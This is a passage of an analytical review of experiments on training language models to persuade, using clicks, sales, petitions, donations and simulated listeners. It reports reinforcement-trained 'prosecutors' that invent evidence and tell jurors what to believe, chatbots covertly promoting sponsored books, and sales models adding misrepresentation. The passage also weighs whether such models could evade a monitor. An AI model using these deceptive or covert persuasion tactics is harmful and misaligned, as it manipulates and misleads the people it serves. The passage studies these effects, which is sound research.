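| Stage | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference | Typical chance error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
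| Views | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | None |
| Clicks | 31,000 | 33,077 | 2,077 | About 250 |
| Purchases | 620 | 662 | 42 | About 36 |

The difference in clicks is about eight times its typical chance error, while the difference in purchases is hardly larger than its typical chance error. Purchase comparisons are even less reliable for the pairs that trained the reward model, because an ad with the minimum of 2,000 views would have about 62 clicks but only one purchase. If one text led to one sale and another to two, the developer would have almost no idea which was better.

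Using clicks in this way works only if the extra visitors are about as likely to buy as the others. If the share of visitors who bought fell from 2 per cent to 1.87 per cent, any gain in purchases from AdLlama's extra clicks would disappear. A teasing text could easily have this effect by attracting people who are curious but don't want the product. Meta's test measured clicks, not purchases, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

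### Product titles on a shopping site

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write product titles for a large shopping site. The researchers, most of whom work for Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall group, used a language model to write five titles for each of 200,000 products. They showed these titles and the human-written ones to shoppers for two weeks. When a generated title got a higher click rate than the human-written one, they used the two as a training pair.

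Many of these wins were luck, because most products had few views. In an earlier trial, a model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 57.6 per cent for a model trained on products with more than 500. The researchers therefore repeated the same test with a second group of shoppers. They gave a pair full weight if the same title won in both groups and half weight if it didn't. They also gave larger wins more weight.

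They then tested several methods on a million other products, with these results relative to the human-written titles.

| How the model wrote titles | Share of titles that beat the human one | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple instruction | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| By imitating a good title for a similar product | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| After fine-tuning on the most-clicked titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
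| After direct preference optimisation on the pairs | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| After the same training, with pairs weighted by size and reliability | 60.2% | +4.76% |

This result is stronger evidence that clicks can teach a model a skill it lacked than Meta's test was. With a simple instruction, the model wrote clearly worse titles than the people who normally write them, but after training on clicks it wrote better titles than they did. Training it to imitate only the winning titles helped much less than training it on both winning and losing titles, as in the experiments on political attitudes. However, the model was small (7 billion parameters), and a current large model might start out better and gain less.

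The gain was smaller when the site adopted the method for all its traffic in late 2024. Clicks, which were the reward, rose by 1.11 per cent. Revenue per thousand views, which was measured but not used as a reward, rose by 1.02 per cent. The rise in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that shoppers bought more, because a site that charges advertisers by the click earns more when clicks increase.

### Whether a click shows persuasion

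A sceptic could say that neither company trained a model to persuade, because a click shows attention rather than belief. Someone who clicks on an ad for a kettle may only want to know the price. The product titles partly support this objection. Chen and colleagues describe the human-written titles as informative but stuffed with keywords, and the model's titles as shorter and more appealing, so some of the extra clicks may have come from shoppers who found it easier to tell what the product was.

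The objection is right about what these models learned, but the same training method would work with any act that a company can count often enough. Meta's reward model was only slightly better than chance, yet training on it still produced a measurable gain across thousands of advertisers. Jiang and colleagues suggest applying the method to public campaigns on vaccination and energy use. A model rewarded for the number of people who booked a vaccination would be learning to change what people do about their health.

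The click experiments therefore support the premise that easily collected human reactions can train a model quickly, but they do not show how much influence such training can produce. That depends partly on whether a chatbot's text can get people to do something more significant than click.

### Purchases

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to receive after the study. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. They made this decision again after learning which books the system had promoted.

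| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the disclosure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 |
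| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the promotion clearly caused the difference. Of every 100 people who talked with the openly promotional chatbot, 61 chose a sponsored book, but about 27 would have done so with neutral descriptions. A company that rewarded the chatbot for every sponsored choice would also give it credit for those 27.

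The chatbots rarely invented facts. They mostly praised the sponsored books and talked down the others by adding warnings or describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues found that talking down the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did, although this is only a correlation. Checking for false statements would miss most of this influence.

Few participants seemed to regret their choice. Before the disclosure, 30 to 39 per cent kept their book, with no clear difference between the five conditions. In the promotional conditions, the disclosure lowered this share by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had really convinced people. The evidence for this is limited, because most people in every condition preferred a dollar to the book and nobody spent their own money.

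A shop could include regret in the reward by subtracting returns from sales. But people in the experiment changed their minds after the researchers told them about the promotion, and real shoppers would seldom find out about it. Spending is also a poor measure of whether advice was good. An article in ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products.

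### Donations and petitions

The PersuasionForGood dataset of 2019 contains about a thousand text conversations in which one crowdworker asks another to give part of their pay to a children's charity, along with the amount given. The donations were recorded to measure persuasion, but a developer could also train a reward model on them. The dataset is small for this purpose. If half of people normally donate, detecting a rise to 55 per cent between two versions of a chatbot takes about 1,600 conversations with each.

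*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, in which leading models talked with 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated. In the first experiment, participants also gave 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

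The strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers tested eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

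Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing a petition in either experiment. They compared only 15 conditions in the first and eight in the second, so they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. The people who responded also differed, with attitudes changing mainly among those who had not supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mainly from those who already did.

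A chatbot rewarded for signatures might therefore learn to mobilise supporters rather than convert opponents. Mobilising supporters could decide a close election, but it is a different skill from changing the attitudes that surveys measure. Each kind of human reaction seems to measure a different part of social influence, which complicates the argument's second premise.

Getting people to act once may not have a lasting effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but had no detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later. A reward given at the time of the donation would not distinguish a loyal donor from someone who gives once.

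### From measuring acts to training on them

In the experiments on books, petitions and charity, researchers told existing models to persuade people and counted what those people did. They didn't use these actions as rewards, so the results show how persuasive the models already were, not what training on purchases or donations would add. It is unclear whether any company trains a sales or fundraising chatbot on completed sales or donations, since a company that did would have little reason to publish the details.

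Training on clicks, purchases or donations would need more conversations than training on attitudes, because a yes or no carries less information than a number from 0 to 100. If half of people sign a petition, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 10,000 conversations with each version of the model, compared with about 900 for a 2-point change on an attitude scale. Paying participants for that many conversations would be expensive, which is one reason to train on simulated donors instead. A large shop would not have this problem, because its customers talk with its chatbot anyway and it already records their purchases.

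A developer without customers would need someone else's conversations, labelled with what each person did afterwards. The canvassing study produced thousands of such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples and withheld the rest, partly to protect personal data and partly because the labelled transcripts could be used to train persuasion models.

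## Training persuaders against simulated listeners

A developer who can't collect enough conversations with people can train a persuader on a second language model that plays the listener. The persuader, or sender, makes its case. The listener replies and rates how strongly it now believes the claim, and the change in that rating is the reward. Williams and colleagues also had simulated users rate replies, but they rewarded approval rather than a change in belief.

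Simulated listeners provide the cheapest training signal, because the developer doesn't have to recruit or pay anyone. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches for 1,024 products, with 20 simulated customers choosing between two pitches for each. Paying real people to make these 20,480 choices would cost about $5,850 at Prolific's minimum pay and fees, assuming each choice took a minute. With simulated customers, a training run required an hour or two on one chip, plus the fees for the model that played the customers.

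Simulation also makes credit assignment easier. Asking a person for their opinion after every message would spoil the conversation, but a program can check a simulated listener's belief at any point. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) proposes checking it after each turn, so the sender gets a separate reward for every message.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

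In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors. The cases came from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell an invented fact from a real one, which is much harder in an open debate. They used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing.

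The prosecutor argued for three rounds before a juror played by a larger Qwen model. After each round, the juror gave a probability of guilt from 0 to 1. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward was

final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encouraged the model to lay out its answer correctly. A prosecutor who moved the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.6 would earn 0.5 plus this small bonus, regardless of whether the defendant was guilty or the evidence was real.

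Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The juror started out 10 per cent sure of guilt, so the largest possible shift was 0.9, and a shift of 0.86 left the juror about 96 per cent sure. Invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six.

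In one case, from before 1914, two men were on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented, but it cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and "a public-house surveillance video", which could not have existed at the time. It also told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90 per cent.

The models also invented more claims when persuading a buyer to view a house and when giving nutrition advice, two tasks they had not trained on. The number more than doubled for the 8-billion-parameter model. The nutrition test was narrow, with only 28 combinations of the same five facts, but the house test had 211 versions and gave a similar result.

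### Why inventing evidence paid

Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies to find out which ones the reward favoured, and adjusted for differences between cases and instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with large shifts in belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training could favour whichever strategies were easiest to discover.

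The juror's instructions probably explain part of this result. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and the stubborn juror was also told to demand overwhelming and corroborated proof. To go from 10 to 90 per cent sure of guilt, a rational juror needs evidence that is 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Few real witnesses can provide evidence that strong, but an invented confession can be that convincing. By the end of training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained an invented claim, compared with 73 per cent of games with the neutral one. A human juror might have asked to see the note, and when Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their effect on real people, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points.

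Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model doesn't recognise this. To separate the two, they collected 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models from each stage whether the claims were facts about the case. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the later models were worse at recognising them. The models also made more errors when a judge interrupted the trial to ask than when they were asked outside the trial.

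The researchers conclude that both deception and hallucination occurred. However, a model trained to win over a judge may also defend its case when the judge questions it, even though it is required to answer truthfully. Some of the errors counted as hallucination could therefore be deception.

### What reduced the dishonest tactics

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies against 11 tactics they classed as misaligned, including false information, threats and dictating the juror's belief. The ranges in the table cover both model sizes.

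| Remedy | Change in misaligned tactics per game | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| A list of allowed and forbidden tactics | 6 to 14% fewer before reinforcement learning | The tactics soon returned |
| The list, plus honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini | 16 to 45% fewer before reinforcement learning | The tactics returned, but less often |
| The list, plus a penalty for each tactic | 55 to 57% fewer after 200 steps | Belief shift rose by 26 to 27% |
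| The list, the examples and the penalty | 61 to 72% fewer after 200 steps | Belief shift rose by 31 to 49% |
| Training to recognise invented claims | Almost no change | Recognition became nearly perfect |

Without a penalty, the belief shift had risen by 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger one, so making the models honest made them much less persuasive. Listing the forbidden tactics failed on its own, even though the models' written reasoning showed that they knew which tactics were on the list. The models learned to recognise false claims but still made them, because the reward favoured such claims.

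The penalty subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic used in a game, so inventing evidence increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. But the penalty counted each kind only once, so a prosecutor who had invented one claim could invent five more without a further penalty. The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted facts.

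The same Qwen model played the juror and looked for forbidden tactics, so the prosecutors might have learned to hide them from it. In a check of 30 games, including some from penalised models, human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts. This makes widespread evasion unlikely, although the reviewers saw the model's verdicts first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Persuading by choosing what to reveal

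A sender can also gain by controlling what the listener learns, without lying. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which describes how to do this even when the listener is rational and knows the sender's motives. Suppose that 20 per cent of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts 20 defendants in 100. If the prosecutor instead commits to a test that flags all the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, it flags 40 defendants in 100. Half of those 40 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, twice as many as before, despite knowing how the test works and being told no lies. Economists call designing what the listener learns in this way information design.

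Cheng and You trained a sender, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to argue for claims from debate websites and similar collections. The listener was a larger Llama model that gave its stance on a seven-point scale. Training raised the listener's average movement towards the sender's side over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also made the sender more persuasive with two listeners it had not trained on, by up to 0.33 points with a Mistral model and 0.07 with a Qwen model. The trained sender was still far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points without this training.

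Cheng and You report, with examples, that the sender learned some information design, since its messages contained more information and were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched the evidence more closely. But the debate topics had no fixed list of evidence, so it is hard to tell whether the extra information was true. The Old Bailey prosecutors also learned to supply more information, and much of it was invented.

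### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the model learned to imitate the version most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The table gives results for text feedback. "Unsupported figures" are numbers that don't appear in the source, and El and Zou count them as disinformation.

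| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most problems became more common, but some of the increases were tiny. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales that the abstract pairs with this rise came from the other training method. The increase in unsupported figures in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to attribute to chance.

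The side effects also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again on average. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not become more common, and encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts fell slightly.

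### Making listeners more realistic

The first simulated audience included fictional characters. One biography that El and Zou print describes a girl from Kansas with a dog called Toto, and another describes a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Researchers have since tried to base simulated listeners on data from real people.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) uses the PersuasionForGood conversations about charity donations. At each turn, the sender chooses one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic, and then usually retrieves a suitable line from the original conversations. A separate program estimates the donor's personality from the latest exchange as 81 numbers, which the sender uses to choose its next strategy. The reward gives a weight of 0.4 each to the donor's agreement to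 donate and to the amount, and subtracts a penalty with a weight of 0.2 when the donor changes their mind.

Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty made simulated donors go back on their promises less often and slightly increased donations. But their example shows that a simulated donor can be unreliable. When the sender asked how much the donor would give, the donor asked whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today", as if it were the fundraiser.

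Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave listeners a formula for changing their minds instead of a personality. One such formula, Grether's model, can be written for a question of guilt as

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Suppose a juror starts 10 per cent sure of guilt, which is odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence of strength 9. A rational juror, with α and β both equal to 1, becomes 50 per cent sure. A juror who underreacts to evidence, with β at 0.5, becomes only 25 per cent sure. A juror who gives too little weight to the starting odds, with α at 0.5, becomes 75 per cent sure.

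Large models could follow such rules when instructed, while small ones needed training. Senders trained on a mixture of these listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than senders trained only on rational ones, even when the test listener was GPT-5-mini. The researchers also estimated α and β for each of 446 Old Bailey sessions from the real verdicts. With the stronger models, listeners that used these values matched real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 per cent more often than listeners with a described personality. This tests the simulation against real decisions, but a verdict reflects the whole trial, so we can't tell from it how much any one argument moved the jury.

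### Whether the same tactics work on people

A tactic that moves a language model may have no effect on a person. A model told that guilt is now 90 per cent likely, for example, might follow the number as an instruction, while a person might resent it. Language models also differ greatly from one another. In Cheng and You's experiments, single messages from the same untrained sender moved the Mistral listener by 1.21 points and the Llama listener by −0.01, so at least one of the two must be a poor guide to people.

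Simulated listeners also tend to be too easily persuaded. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested messages about environmental behaviour and found effects 7.5 points larger on simulated copies of its participants than on the participants themselves. For invented participants, the gap was 11.1 points. This matters less for training if a listener exaggerates the effect of every message equally, because the most persuasive message still gets the highest reward.

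Training goes wrong when the simulated listener ranks messages differently than people do, and there is some evidence that this happens. Cheng and You cite earlier work at Anthropic in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgements. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when models guessed what makes an answer engaging.

Even a poor ranking can be useful if it costs almost nothing to produce. Suppose the effects of a sender's possible replies on people have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the simulated scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those effects. The best-scoring of 12 replies would then be about 1 point more persuasive than average, compared with 3.3 points if the scores were perfect. But heavier optimisation would probably favour replies that exploit the simulated listener's quirks, and the real gain could shrink or disappear.

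El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches, one written by the Llama model before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as its 55.9 per cent success with simulated customers.

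This is the best evidence that persuasion learned in simulation carries over to people, but the test covered only sales, nobody spent any money, and participants had little chance to notice an invented feature. El and Zou also treated all 925 answers as independent, although there were only 49 pairs of pitches. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

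The other trained persuaders do not appear to have been tested on people in a comparable way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated jurors may not respond as people would. Cheng and You asked 45 people whether the simulated listener's reactions to DeepSeek-R1 were reasonable, which doesn't show whether the trained sender would persuade anyone. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) checks simulated listeners more directly by comparing them with real people in conversations where the human persuader earned $1 for every 20 percentage points of change.

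A developer could train a persuader against simulated listeners and pay people only to test the result. These tests would cost a few thousand dollars per comparison and would let the developer discard versions that had learned only to exploit the simulated listeners.

The objection is also much weaker where language models make the decisions. El and Zou point out that shoppers may increasingly send AI assistants to choose products for them. The simulated customers used to train a sales model would then be almost the same kind of listener as the assistants it sells to, and a tactic that persuades only language models would still sell the product.

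## How much persuasive skill comes from general capability

If ordinary chatbots already persuade well, rewards for persuasion may matter less than the argument implies. Chatbots know a great deal and write quickly, so persuasive skill could be a by-product of general capability. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The paper came out in June 2026 and has since been revised.

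### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then discussed it in a text chat, typically for 14 minutes. A program randomly matched participants with a human or an AI and didn't tell them which. Across the experiments, the researchers used six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and instructed them to persuade with information. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

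| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on attitudes (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
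| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the policies, and the best persuader stood to win £1,000. The coaching tool showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said in their place. According to the argument's first premise, this kind of quick feedback is the key to learning. The coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 point, which was within the margin of error, though eight hours is a short time to learn.

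The AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the proposal (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, 3.7 points at the 75th). This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. But the models clearly did more than strengthen existing opinions.

No individual matched the AI either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, counting coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

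Much of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Length, speed and knowledge

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To measure the effect of this difference, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed in some conversations. In those conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

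This result supports both halves of the rival explanation. Speed and length explain the model's lead, but a slowed model still matched champion debaters who had spent about 16 paid hours preparing. It presumably drew on what it had learned in training.

The researchers think that longer messages persuade more because they contain more checkable claims. Length limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75 per cent. Participants were poor at noticing errors, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with how much they thought the other side had made things up.

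The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many in about the same number of words but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen claims that better answered the other person's doubts. The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

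The AI was faster partly because the debates were typed. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. A chatbot would need about two minutes to say 294 words aloud, and a human opponent could say just as much in that time. The experiments also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers might therefore do much better in person, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages.

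The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss policy with a stranger, and the topics came from one country. The AI's lead held in nearly all the subgroups the researchers examined, but people who would never join such a study, or who hear the argument from a friend or a doctor, may react differently.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

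People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI, a gap of 14.7 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

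The stakes were much lower than in ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36 each, while nobody in the experiment could give more than a bonus they had just received. Each ten-minute conversation raised less than 7 pence but cost about £23, because the researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour. They also didn't test a slowed AI on donations, so we don't know whether speed explains why the AI raised more money. Earlier work on petitions gives some reason to doubt that it does, because giving people information was a poor way to get signatures.

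### Whether people argue back

An AI might also persuade well because people resist it less, an advantage that would not come from capability or training. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but both groups were talking with a language model instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

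People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations and words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because it makes them search for reasons to keep their opinion.

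Three results fit this account. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when he gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

This may partly explain why the slowed AI was less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants who they were talking with, and participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one. If they took it for a person, they may have argued back more. The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections.

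Results from other experiments differ on how much the AI label matters. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, tested whether the effect of a chatbot's arguments depends on people thinking the messenger is an AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that beliefs changed whether people thought the chatbot was a machine or a person. The experiment presented the supposed human as an expert, and people may argue less with an expert than with another participant.

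Other experiments with one-way messages have also given a different result. In those described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, everyone read the same argument against their own view, and those who thought an AI had written it were more receptive. But people may be willing to hear or share an argument without accepting it.

People may also stay silent because they have dismissed the AI. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment with 482 American adults on dilemmas such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. Participants became more confident when a chatbot agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. However, they read only one reply, and a chatbot has few facts to offer on such dilemmas. People's reluctance to argue probably helps an AI most when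 it also has something informative to say.

### Whether human ratings still contributed

Hackenburg and colleagues steered all six models with instructions and describe no training for persuasion. Strong persuasion therefore doesn't seem to require a dedicated reward. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that training on quick measures of influence makes AI persuasive.

The researchers chose the information strategy for the AI's instructions because it had changed attitudes most in their earlier experiments, where it beat a plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points. That difference is about half of the AI's lead over the debaters. Choosing one instruction from eight is very mild optimisation, but it uses measured attitude change as a signal. The canvassers had no such guidance, though human persuaders who said they had relied on facts did no better than the others.

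The other reason is that all six models are commercial chatbots, which companies normally train partly on human ratings. Fast hardware explains why a model can write 294 words in a moment, but not why those words contain so many claims. Raters may have encouraged this by favoring replies full of claims. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of their learning by 11.8 points and of their enjoyment of the conversation by 6.4 points, so long, informative replies evidently gain approval as well as persuade. Participants' sense of having learned something was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

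The two explanations are hard to separate in existing chatbots. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment on lifestyle choices in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also agreed with people more often and used more pleasantries.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came closer to separating the stages of training. They took a Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters, altered it so that it seldom refused requests, and trained it in three steps:

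1. It learned to imitate web pages about conspiracy theories, which removed its remaining reluctance to write persuasive text.
2. It learned to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. It learned from pairs of arguments, in which the preferred one had changed readers' opinions more.

The researchers then showed texts on ten political issues to 835 Americans. Average attitudes shifted by 0.10 on the study's scale after texts from the first step, 0.18 after the second and 0.19 after the third. Only the gain from the second step was statistically significant. A neutral text and GPT-4's texts each shifted attitudes by about 0.05.

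Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the third step may have failed because it reused the data from the second. Its pairs also recorded persuasion, not approval, and Meta had already put the original chatbot through post-training, so the experiment can't show what ratings contribute. GPT-4's poor result is hard to rely on, because a supplementary analysis in the same paper puts GPT-4 clearly ahead of the neutral text. If the result held, it would seem to count against the capability explanation, since GPT-4 is a far more capable model. The study was also not preregistered.

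The experiment on approval training described earlier could separate the two explanations if it also limited what the models write. Both the starting model and the approval model would write freely in half of their conversations, and in the other half they would be held to the same length, delay and number of claims. If the approval model is more persuasive only when it writes freely, it mainly learned from ratings to say more. If it is still more persuasive under the limits, it learned something else about persuasion. If it is no more persuasive even when it writes freely, general capability or some other part of training better explains its persuasive skill.

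Under the same assumptions as before, detecting a 2-point difference between the free and limited leads would take about 1,800 conversations in each of the four groups. At $4.29 per conversation, the test would cost about $31,000, or somewhat more if slow replies lengthen the conversations. Repeating it with a larger model would show how much capability adds when neither version has learned from ratings.

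Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer another test because developers can train this skill with verifiable rewards alone. If such training made a model more persuasive, approval could not be the cause. Direct evidence is scarce. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, moved simulated listeners much further than a small model trained to persuade them, but it was also far larger. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, replies arrived in under a second, which left almost no time for long reasoning. Comparing one model with its reasoning switched on and off, at equal reply length, would show whether thinking longer makes an argument more convincing or only more correct.

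## Why strategic judgement gets less feedback

A developer who wants a more persuasive chatbot can measure persuasion within minutes and reward it. The argument's fourth premise is that strategic judgement has no comparable measure. This seems largely true of long-range decisions, but it is much less true of forecasting, an important part of judgement for which developers now train models on the outcomes of real events.

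### What scoring a decision would take

Suppose a bus company is negotiating pay with its drivers' union. It can open with a firm offer or a generous one, and after two years it will know whether it avoided a strike and kept its drivers at a cost it could afford. To train a model to recommend the better offer, a developer would have to wait for those results and also work out what the other offer would have brought. It would also need many similar negotiations, with unions that kept responding to offers in the same way.

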